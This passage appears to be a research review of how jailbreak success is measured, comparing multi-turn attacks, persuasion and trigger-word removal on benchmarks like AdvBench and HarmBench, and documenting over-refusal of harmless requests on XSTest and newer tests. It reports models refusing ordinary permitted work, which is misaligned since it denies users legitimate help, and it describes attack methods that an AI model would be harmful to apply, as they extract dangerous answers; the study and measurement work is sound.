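An attack with an independent 10% chance of working on each attempt has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. Rewriting requests in the past tense also reached 88% on GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge, even though 57% of first attempts succeeded, because some requests were much more resistant than others. Two attacks can therefore have the same success rate over 20 attempts even if one is almost six times as likely to work the first time.

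Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation. They give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected success rate after $N$ attempts is then

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

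where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $N$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts help only slowly.

The past-tense success rates of 57% after one attempt and 88% after twenty correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.44 and a $\beta$ of about 0.33. The resulting distribution is U-shaped, meaning that many requests succeed on nearly every attempt and many others hardly ever do. It implies a success rate of 84% after ten attempts, with the next ten adding only four points, which fits the levelling off that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed.

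Which of two attacks works better can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Feng and colleagues compared small random changes to a request's text with prompts from a language model trained to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the random changes did worse on the first attempt but were ahead by the fifteenth.

Multi-turn attacks are especially hard to compare with single prompts, because each turn gives the attacker another chance. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts, and credits the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Since requests vary in difficulty, five real attempts would probably do somewhat worse, so the conversation may have helped. To measure how much, researchers would have to give the single-turn attack five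 attempts too.

### Putting a whole conversation into one prompt

If a multi-turn attack works because each turn makes the model less likely to refuse, sending the same messages all at once should work less well. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 537 conversations in which human testers had obtained harmful answers. They combined the testers' messages from each conversation into a single prompt, using three fixed layouts, and counted an answer as harmful if a judge model scored it at least 0.25 out of 1. The table gives success rates in per cent.

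| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three layouts | Single prompt, best layout for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 percentage points comes from the last column, where the single prompt gets three attempts and the conversation gets one. Individually, the layouts beat the conversation in six of twelve comparisons, once by only 0.1 points. Condensing the conversation also reduced the share of GPT-4o mini's answers with the maximum harm score, from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. Condensing therefore keeps most of a conversation's success rate but does not reliably increase it.

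The single prompts also contained messages that people had already found to work, so their success does not show that the conversations were unnecessary. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) examined this more closely by removing the earliest messages from successful automated attacks and replaying the rest unchanged, while the model wrote new replies. On average, roughly the last half of the messages was enough to reach the same harm score, within a small tolerance. In two-message attacks, the second message alone was enough more than half the time.

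They point out that the attacker may have needed the removed messages to discover the later ones. Because the model's replies vary, a shortened sequence can also succeed by chance, which would make the earlier messages look less important than they were.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, pasted entire multi-turn jailbreak conversations, including the model's replies, into one user message, and the attack generally still worked. This suggests that the accumulated text matters more than its division into turns. It is not a practical shortcut, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies.

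### Evidence that more turns expose more failures

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3 8B trained with "circuit breakers", a method that disrupts the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded in 54.2% of runs. In the original study of circuit breakers, other researchers had found an average success rate of 3.8% for a range of single-turn attacks.

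The two figures come from different requests, judges and budgets, so the 50-point gap does not measure what the extra turns contributed. The multi-turn attacker could take up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. There were also only ten harmful requests, with success rates ranging from 7.1% to 94.4%. A comparison within the study is safer. Hardening, which worked well against single prompts, reduced the multi-turn attack's success rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%.

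One possible reason multi-step attacks work is that the model fails to recognise the harm once a conversation has led up to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless single-turn examples, then applied them to the final harmful answer in five successful attacks. The probes classified much more of that answer as harmful when it followed a direct request than when it followed the full conversation. The amount classified as harmful generally fell as more turns were included. However, five conversations is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some other difference between single requests and long conversations.

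*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns covering 2,665 harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often than single-turn prompts with the same aims, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

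The benchmark favours conversations because it includes only generated conversations that had already worked well against a set of models, whereas the single prompts came from a different generator, apparently without that filter. Picking the categories where single prompts did worst also tends to exaggerate the gap between the two, because some of those low scores will be due to chance.

Another problem is that the measured success rate depended on the judge. On one DeepSeek model, Llama Guard classified 83.3% of the conversations as successful, while GPT-4o mini classified 26.6% as successful. The judges' agreement with human raters ranged from 13.4% to 92.6%, depending on the judge and the model. MultiBreak is good evidence that conversations can expose failures that a particular set of single prompts misses, but weaker evidence that the extra turns are the cause.

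### Multi-turn attacks under equal conditions

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate an attack's quality from the test conditions. It ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. Crescendo moves gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones, and Foot-In-The-Door builds on small acts of compliance. Chain of Attack steers the conversation toward the harmful subject step by step, ActorBreaker approaches the subject through related people or things, and X-Teaming uses several language models to plan and revise the attack.

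In the original settings, each attack had its own judge and up to 50 exchanges with the model. Zhang and colleagues then limited all five attacks to ten exchanges each, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they required three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table shows success rates on GPT-5, in per cent.

| Attack | Original settings | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Limited budget and three judges agree |
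|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo came last in the original settings but second under equal conditions, and it came first on the other three models. Foot-In-The-Door's score hardly depended on its budget but fell 59 points when all three judges had to agree, so much of its apparent strength came from a lenient judge.

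Zhang and colleagues replaced one component of Crescendo at a time to find out which parts of an attack matter. The method of writing messages made the most difference. The rules for revising a failed message and for deciding whether to continue, retry or start again made a moderate difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, both write each message based on the conversation so far, which may explain their advantage.

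Running one fixed plan repeatedly, with random variation in the messages, eventually did about as well as preparing many different plans. This favours simplicity in one sense, since Crescendo has the simpler plan. But the benchmark includes no single-message attacks, so it does not test whether past-tense rewording would match Crescendo if it also had ten tries and had to satisfy the same three judges.

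### Are real jailbreaks complicated?

Laboratory attacks may not resemble what people do in practice. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered over two million real conversations from public chatbots, a site where users shared their chats, and events at the DEF CON hacking conference. They analysed a sample of 103,981 for features such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was.

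Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Of 36 comparisons between types of conversation, 33 showed a negligible difference. The largest difference was in length, with an effect size of 0.20. Ignoring ties, a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The finding depends on an unusual definition of a successful jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as one if an automatic classifier rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic. A user who swore at a chatbot and got an insult back could therefore count, even though the model had refused nothing, while a polite question about the past that drew dangerous instructions in a calm tone probably would not. The study shows that toxic conversations usually look like other conversations, but it provides little evidence about how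 much effort it takes to overcome a refusal.

Measurements of the finished text also don't show how hard it was to write. An attacker might try hundreds of prompts before finding a short, plain one that works. Creo and colleagues suggest that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become, but people may also write simple jailbreaks because simple ones work.

### Simple persuasion

An attack can be simple without relying on surface features. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary persuasion makes models more likely to explain how to produce regulated substances. They used seven principles from social psychology, including authority, flattery and shared identity, and compared each persuasive prompt with a control prompt that lacked the appeal. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini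 and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering.

Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The baseline is high partly because the researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. The 16-point increase therefore applies to borderline requests, and might be smaller for requests that models firmly refuse.

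Commitment had the largest effect of the seven principles, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. It was also a small multi-turn attack, since the model first answered an easier, related request. In Meincke and colleagues' example, the control had no first exchange, so the effect could come from the extra context as well as from any tendency to stay consistent. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 percentage points on average.

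Flattery or a claim of shared identity doesn't make the requested information less dangerous, but unlike a change of layout, it has to convey something about the user or the situation to persuade. Explicit references to this sometimes appeared in the models' reasoning, including a remark that the user was "trying to butter me up". A model that only checked requests for trigger words should not respond to such appeals at all. However, the size of the effects varied with the wording of each principle, so some of the difference may come from particular words. Testing several paraphrases of the same appeal would help separate the effect of its wording from that of its meaning.

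Optimised suffixes, by contrast, take a great deal of computation to find, yet they may add nothing a reader could understand. How much work an attack takes is therefore a poor guide to whether it exploits wording or meaning.

### What rankings of attacks can show about refusal

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which attack is stronger, or which system is safer, rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. Comparisons between simple and multi-step attacks are a good example. The evidence supports the claim that simple changes sometimes match multi-step attacks, but not that they generally beat them.

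How often an attack succeeds can depend more on the target model than on the choice of attack. In tests that Wei, Lee and Erichson published in October 2026, X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on 80.5% of requests to Llama-3.3 70B but on only 13.8% of those to GPT-5.6 Luna. ActorBreaker's rates were 32.7% and 8.2%. A ranking of attacks on one model in one year may therefore not hold for another model or year.

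Developers who want to know how much harm a determined attacker could do need success rates over many attempts, including conversations. The first attempt is usually more useful for studying why models refuse, because it shows how often one change turns a refusal into an answer. A weaker attack can also be more informative than a stronger one. A long conversation might succeed 90% of the time, but it changes the context, the vocabulary and the information available to the model all at once. Replacing a single word while keeping the request and its likely use the same would give much clearer evidence that refusal depends on wording, even if it turned only 5% of refusals into answers.

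## Removing alarming words from safety tests

In February 2026, Golchin and Wetter tried a large-scale version of the word-replacement experiment. In *The AI Safety Illusion*, a summary of their paper, they argue that standard tests of refusal are full of alarming phrases that real attackers would avoid. When they removed these phrases, models that had refused nearly every request answered most of them. They conclude that refusals on these tests are "largely driven" by trigger words and not by harmful intent. The fall in refusals is too large to dismiss, but its cause is less certain. The rewording also moved each request to an invented setting and may have hidden what the user wanted.

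### What the test sets contain

Golchin and Wetter first counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests, and in the 200 standard requests of HarmBench, a 2024 test set. Some, such as "steal", sound harmful on their own, while others, such as "without getting caught", are alarming because of the request they are attached to.

They also measured repetition. A small language model turned each item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they compared every pair of vectors $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

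$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In AdvBench, over 45% of items were near-identical to another item at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench items counted as unique, compared with 94% of a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The mathematics set makes it easy for AdvBench to look repetitive. Its problems are little stories about different people and objects, whereas AdvBench items are short instructions that often open with the same words. Those items would look fairly similar even if they asked for different things. A set of short harmless instructions would have been a better baseline. The duplication is also mainly a problem with AdvBench. When Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank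 from 520 items to 207, but HarmBench kept all 200.

Others had noticed the repetition in AdvBench much earlier. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counted 24 items that mention bombs and described them as slight variations on one question. A model that learns to refuse that question therefore gets 4.6% of the test right. The repetition probably comes from the way AdvBench was built. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the set, an uncensored language model wrote the items in batches of ten, each time imitating five examples from a pool of 50 that the researchers had written.

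The two test sets also contain few requests that leave the harm unstated. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) had a language model rate how openly harmful requests stated their aim. Of 647 requests from HarmBench and two other test sets, StrongREJECT and Aegis 2.0, the model classed 335 as blunt, 298 as plain and only 14 as implying the aim. A high refusal rate on such requests is weak evidence of how a model treats indirect ones.

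### The rewording experiment

Golchin and Wetter used the 207 distinct requests in AdvBench, all 200 in HarmBench, and 288 of the 313 in StrongREJECT, leaving out 25 that came from AdvBench. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to remove trigger words from each request and move it to an invented setting, instructing it to preserve the intent. They then sent the original and reworded versions to ten models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for the original wording and then for the new one.

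| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 / 82.6 | 11.0 / 78.5 | 0.4 / 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Sonnet 4 on StrongREJECT) | 2.4 / 79.7 | 8.5 / 70.5 | 1.0 / 74.0 |
| Grok 4 | 17.9 / 90.8 | 36.0 / 80.0 | 20.5 / 93.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 / 81.2 | 0.5 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 84.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 / 89.4 | 5.0 / 79.5 | 0.4 / 91.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 / 91.8 | 14.0 / 80.5 | 1.7 / 93.1 |
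| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 / 92.3 | 21.5 / 81.0 | 8.7 / 96.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5 / 87.0 | 4.0 / 70.5 | 1.4 / 84.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5 / 85.0 | 4.5 / 78.5 | 0.7 / 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 / 95.7 | 0.5 / 83.0 | 0.7 / 94.1 |

The average success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original wording and 87.54% with the new one. For HarmBench the two averages were 10.55% and 79.10%, and for StrongREJECT they were 3.54% and 88.06%. (The online summary gives about 81% for HarmBench, not the paper's 79.10%.) These rates are for one rewording of each request, whereas the 88% for the past tense on GPT-4o allowed 20 attempts. The models did little or no reasoning before they answered, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

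A model's score on the original wording poorly predicted its score on the new wording. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest original HarmBench requests, at 0.5% each, but the most reworded ones. Grok 4 answered 36% of the originals, far more than any other model, but was close to the average after rewording. Choosing the model that answered the fewest HarmBench requests could therefore mean choosing one of the most vulnerable to an attacker who words requests carefully.

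The starting rate on StrongREJECT is low partly because its developers kept only requests that the leading models of the time refused, according to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Any change of wording was therefore much more likely to turn refusals into answers than the reverse. The increase would exaggerate the effect of rewording on harmful requests in general, but this selection does not make the answers to the reworded requests any less harmful.

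### How reliable was the judge?

GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and rated the answers to them on two five-point scales, one for harm and one for how easily someone could apply the answer in the real world. An attack succeeded if the answer reached one of the top three levels on both scales. The lowest passing level for harm allowed for "limited completeness", and the lowest for practicality covered answers that were "not immediately operational". A success could therefore be anything from detailed instructions to suggestions that needed much more work.

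The judge rated 99% of the harmful answers on AdvBench and 98% on HarmBench as practical, so the practicality rating made almost no difference. The models may have given usable information nearly every time, or the scale may have been too lenient to separate useful answers from vague ones.

Three human experts checked a random sample of 100 answers. The judge agreed with their majority vote on 90% of answers for harm and 94% for practicality. Pairs of experts agreed with each other less often, on 82% and 77%. Golchin and Wetter take this as evidence that the judge is a reliable substitute for human experts.

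Raw agreement is a weak measure here, because most answers fell into the same class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Golchin and Wetter did not report kappa because, they said, a dominant class makes it less informative. But a dominant class also makes raw agreement look better than it is. If the judge and the experts each called 88% of the answers harmful, they would agree on 79% of them by chance, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.53, which is moderate. The experts' 82% agreement with one another would give only 0.15. The real shares may have been different, but if they were similar, the experts themselves found it hard to agree on which answers were harmful.

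Errors of this size could not produce the main result. Even if every disagreement had been a safe answer that the judge flagged, the success rate on AdvBench would have been about 78%, roughly twenty times the rate for the original wording. GPT-5.1 also both reworded the requests and judged the answers, and the effect of this is harder to estimate. A model may tend to classify its own rewording as keeping the original intent, and to find that intent in the answers. A judge from another developer would have been a useful check.

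### Were trigger words the cause?

The experiment changed the vocabulary and the setting of each request together, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Changing the setting can have a large effect by itself, as it did in the role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues, which kept the harmful wording. Golchin and Wetter could have separated the two effects by testing one version with only the words changed and another with only the setting changed.

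Karne partly separates wording from meaning. Language models rewrote the 647 requests so that each had a blunt version, a plain version that named the action in neutral language, and a version that only implied the aim. Karne sent each version to Google's Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once, then repeated the test on Qwen3-32B. Karne also ran the requests through four guard models, which only classify text as safe or unsafe, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless messages. The table shows the percentage of requests that the two chat models answered and each guard flagged.

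| Wording | Gemma 4 answered | Qwen3 answered | Llama Guard 3 flagged | Qwen3Guard flagged | WildGuard flagged | gpt-oss-safeguard flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.9 | 4.2 | 94 | 99 | 99 | 76 |
| Plain | 11.0 | 17.6 | 77 | 89 | 88 | 74 |
| Implied | 52.6 | 74.5 | 15 | 40 | 54 | 59 |

Changing blunt wording to plain wording removed charged vocabulary and open statements of malice, but accounted for only about a fifth of the total increase in answers on both chat models. Most of the increase came when the request no longer stated its aim. The guards' flag rates follow the same pattern. If refusals depended mainly on alarming words, one would expect the first change to have a larger effect.

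This does not rule out a large role for trigger words. The plain versions still named the harmful action, so they kept some of the words a model might react to. The blunt and plain versions may also have been too similar. Two people ranked the three versions of each of 100 requests by how openly they stated the harm, and they matched the intended order for only 38% and 33% of the requests (guessing would give 17%). In most of the mismatches, they ranked the plain version as more open than the blunt one. The implied versions sometimes used a hypothetical or fictional frame, so Karne's second step has some of the same ambiguity as Golchin and Wetter's rewording.

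Other evidence suggests that alarming words matter but do not explain refusal by themselves. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that models refused legitimate security requests 2.72 times as often when they contained words associated with attacks. Yet these words and claims of authorisation together predicted individual refusals only slightly better than chance. By their figures, only about 5% of the requests contained such words, so the words could not have predicted many refusals however strong their effect. AdvBench includes harmful requests without any obvious trigger word, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* used these requests to vary harm and vocabulary separately without rewriting any prompts.

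### When the text does not reveal the intent

A model can refuse a harmful request on the basis of its meaning only if the meaning is there to be found. Some trigger phrases are part of that meaning. Suppose that one in a hundred people who ask how to open a lock intends to break in, and that burglars are fifty times as likely as other people to add "without the owner noticing". The odds that someone who adds the phrase is a burglar are then

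$$\frac{1}{99}\times 50\approx 0.5,$$

or a probability of about one in three. Removing the phrase returns the probability to about one in a hundred. A model that refused the first version and answered the second might simply be responding to the evidence about what the person intends to do.

Removing the phrase changes how the answer is likely to be used, so the phrase is not a surface feature. The same is true of "without getting caught", which Golchin and Wetter count as a trigger. Replacing "steal" with a neutral word can also remove information, because "steal" means taking something without permission. The reworded request may still come from the same person with the same aim, but the model receives only the request.

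The judge assessed each answer against the original harmful aim, while the tested models saw only the new wording. This is a sensible way to measure whether an attack worked, but it cannot explain why a model answered. A judge who knows that a baker wants to copy a rival's loaf will see general advice about fermentation as help with copying, but the person who gave the advice may have had no reason to suspect the baker's aim.

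One could test whether the reworded requests still conveyed the original aim by showing them to people who had not seen the originals and asking what the writer wanted. Golchin and Wetter report no such test. Their human experts assessed the models' answers, which does not show whether the requests kept that aim. Karne asked two people whether the three versions of a request meant the same thing, and they said yes for 97% and 100% of the sets. But they saw all three versions side by side, so they could use the blunt one to interpret the implied one.

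The guard models in Karne's study come closer to a blind reading, since they saw each version without the others. Of the 340 implied requests that Gemma 4 answered, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 55%, WildGuard 47%, Qwen3Guard 26% and Llama Guard 3 4%. The verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain, as between 17% and 25% of them changed from one run to another. Qwen3Guard was probably reacting to the harm and not to the indirect style, since it flagged only 0.6% of harmless requests that Karne had reworded to be indirect, though the other guards might have been reacting to the style. So at least a quarter of the requests that Gemma 4 answered probably still revealed enough for a careful reader to object. For the rest, either the harm was no longer visible or the guards missed it too.

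No comparable figures exist for Golchin and Wetter's requests. Their study also lacks a harmless control, such as the harmless counterparts that Chowdhury and colleagues put into the same frames as the harmful requests. At least one of those counterparts still contained a harmful request, but leaving out the two faulty pairs changed the results by less than one percentage point. With a similar control, Golchin and Wetter could have checked whether their judge, when told to look for a harmful aim, also found it in answers to harmless requests.

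A model often has to respond without knowing the person's purpose. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested models on parts of criminal tasks and found that they gave more actionable help when the wording was innocent than when it was openly malicious. Claude Sonnet 4's average actionability score was 2.03 with innocent wording and 1.25 with malicious wording. Some of that difference is desirable, because most people who ask an ordinary question about payments or websites are not criminals.

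*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) deals with this uncertainty by assessing answers to ambiguous requests under both the harmful and the legitimate reading. An answer is unsafe if it would be harmful to give to someone with the harmful purpose, even if it also has a legitimate use. It is appropriate if it helps with the legitimate purpose without being unsafe, or if it asks which purpose the person has. As in GPT-5's safety training, safety depends on the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Many of the answers in Golchin and Wetter's experiment would still fail this standard, provided the judge was right about how useful they were.

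### What the scores overstate

The experiment is strong evidence that scores on these test sets overstate how safe a model is against someone who words a request carefully. This holds whether the models reacted to trigger words, were misled by the invented setting or could no longer detect the user's intent, because the attacker gets a harmful answer in each case. Karne found the same with different rewording and different judges. Two automatic graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of 344 requests that Gemma 4 refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softer. Two people also read 200 answers to these requests and rated nearly all of them harmful.

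Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' private safety tests probably have the same weakness, because the developers also reported their models to be safe and the rewording worked on models from every company tested. This evidence is indirect, since a private test could use quite different requests and still miss this attack. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data-labelling services and presents the same findings in a blog post, *The AI Safety Illusion*. Labelbox could gain if people believed existing test sets were inadequate, which is a reason to want an independent replication but does not count against the results themselves.

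No replication or detailed reply seems to have appeared yet. Golchin and Wetter shared their findings with the companies concerned, so newer models may resist this kind of rewording better, but developers' reports on later models do not settle whether they do. At least one developer's test of openly harmful requests had little room left to show improvement. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published results, calls that test "saturated" because the model scored 99.78%. Anthropic (2026) introduced harder safeguard tests with Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as Golchin and Wetter's paper.

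Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to most harmful single requests and rarely refused harmless ones, but Golchin and Wetter also found high scores of this kind with the original wording. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 is more relevant to hidden intent because it found that this model raised concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. Asking about the goal lets an honest user explain what the wording left out, although an attacker can lie.

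## Refusing harmless requests that look harmful

Golchin and Wetter took alarming words out of harmful requests. The opposite test is to put such words into harmless requests. If the words cause refusals, models should refuse these requests too. A question about killing weeds in a garden makes clear what the user wants, so missing information can't explain a refusal.

### XSTest

The best-known test of this kind is XSTest. Röttger and colleagues wrote its harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke" for the soft drink, or a figure of speech, such as "killing time". Others put an alarming action in a harmless setting, such as building a weapon in a video game. The researchers also edited the questions slightly to create 200 harmful counterparts. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Mistral 7B fully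 answered 98.4% of the harmless questions, but also 64% of the harmful ones.

Llama 2 70B refused every harmful question at least in part, but it also fully refused 38% of the harmless ones and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with an explicitly harmless setting.

Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model learned trigger words, probably from its safety data. They could not check this for Llama 2 because Meta had not published that data. This explanation fits some failures less well. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were of questions about the private details of fictional characters, where the model seems to have reacted to the kind of information requested rather than to an alarming word.

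### Results from 2026

Leading models now do very well on XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent its harmless questions to six commercial models in August 2026, along with requests from newer tests. The table shows the percentage each model refused, counting only cases where two judge models agreed.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
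|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest has been public for three years, so developers may have trained their models on similar questions. Röttger and colleagues warned from the start that the test can reveal a weakness but that passing it proves little. The newer tests show that models still over-refuse, though probably at higher rates than in ordinary use. OR-Bench-Hard, for example, consists of automatically generated requests chosen because strong models struggled with them, and some may be less clearly harmless than a question about weeds.

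Some refusals also come from a separate filter, not the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, this filter blocked another 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused.

In specialist fields, refusal rates can be far higher. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology prompts, though it used only 12 prompts, each tried five times. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a test of rare-disease diagnosis in which Claude Fable 5 gave only six answers. Its other responses were blocked before it wrote anything, while three other models refused none of the cases. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text-based environments, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of items, nearly always with a notice about cyber content. The newer versions refused less often.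 These results show that broad safeguards can block a lot of harmless work, but they are weak evidence about trigger words, since a safeguard may cover a whole subject on purpose.

### Replacing a single word

A high refusal rate on XSTest or its successors does not show which part of a request caused the refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested the effect of single words by taking harmless requests that models had refused and replacing one word with a harmless-sounding synonym. Across eight open models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a word that had little influence on the model changed the rate by at most 2 points.

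This is very direct evidence for trigger words, because the request itself stayed the same. However, the 28-point change came from replacing the most influential word in each request, which the researchers found using the model's internal states, so it isn't the effect of a typical word. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms kept the meaning. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the effect may be different in leading commercial models.

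In the same study, inserting an alarming word into a request made the model refuse more often, even though it could often identify the word that did not belong when asked in a separate chat. The model may still have misread the request when answering it, rather than refusing while knowing that the word was irrelevant. In a related test with harmless requests, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

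### What remains of a harmful request without the harm

The harmful requests used in refusal training also contain many harmless elements that could come to trigger refusals. A request may open with "Can you help me" and mention making a video before anything objectionable appears.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-3 8B that others had modified to refuse very little. They used GPT-4o to strip the harm from the harmful requests in a training set and keep the rest. One of the resulting harmless remainders asks how to open an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They then trained the model to minimise

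$$\alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, the first sum covers harmful requests $x_h$ with refusals $y_r$, and the second covers ordinary harmless requests $x_b$ with helpful answers $y_a$. With $\alpha = 1$ the model learns only from refusals. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the harmless examples get most of the weight.

The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

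| Request | Before training | Harmful data only ($\alpha = 1$) | Harmless data mixed in ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainder | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model with the 100% refusal rate was trained only on refusals, so it may have learned to refuse everything. It also refused 96.4% of requests that had little in common with the originals. The last column is better evidence, because that model was also trained to answer ordinary requests. It still refused 71% of the remainders, and it refused less often as the requests became less similar to the training data. Llama 2, trained with a related method, showed a similar decline, from 67% to 32%.

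Rewording the requests without changing their content, however, had almost no effect on refusal. Refusal fell only when the researchers removed part of the content, such as an object or action. This suggests that the model had learned to refuse certain subjects and activities more than particular words. Refusing on this basis is still a shortcut, since asking about a filing cabinet does not make a request harmful. But the filing cabinet is not strictly a surface feature, because removing it changes what the user is asking for.

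Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal states on different requests. Harmless questions that the model refused were closer to the remainders than questions it answered were. This fits their account, but the refused questions might also have been closer to harmful requests in general.

### Training on matched harmless examples

If harmless elements become triggers because the model sees them only alongside refusals, training the model on those elements with helpful answers should reduce refusals of harmless requests. Xue and colleagues trained models on 248 harmless examples made from the remainders (the matched examples) and, for comparison, on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions (the generic examples). Each cell below gives the percentage before training, after training on the generic examples, and after training on the matched examples.

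| Test | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | |
| Ordinary chat questions | 5.0 / 57.2 / 21.1 | 3.3 / 43.3 / 15.0 |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests | 10.0 / 96.0 / 56.0 | 6.0 / 90.0 / 75.0 |
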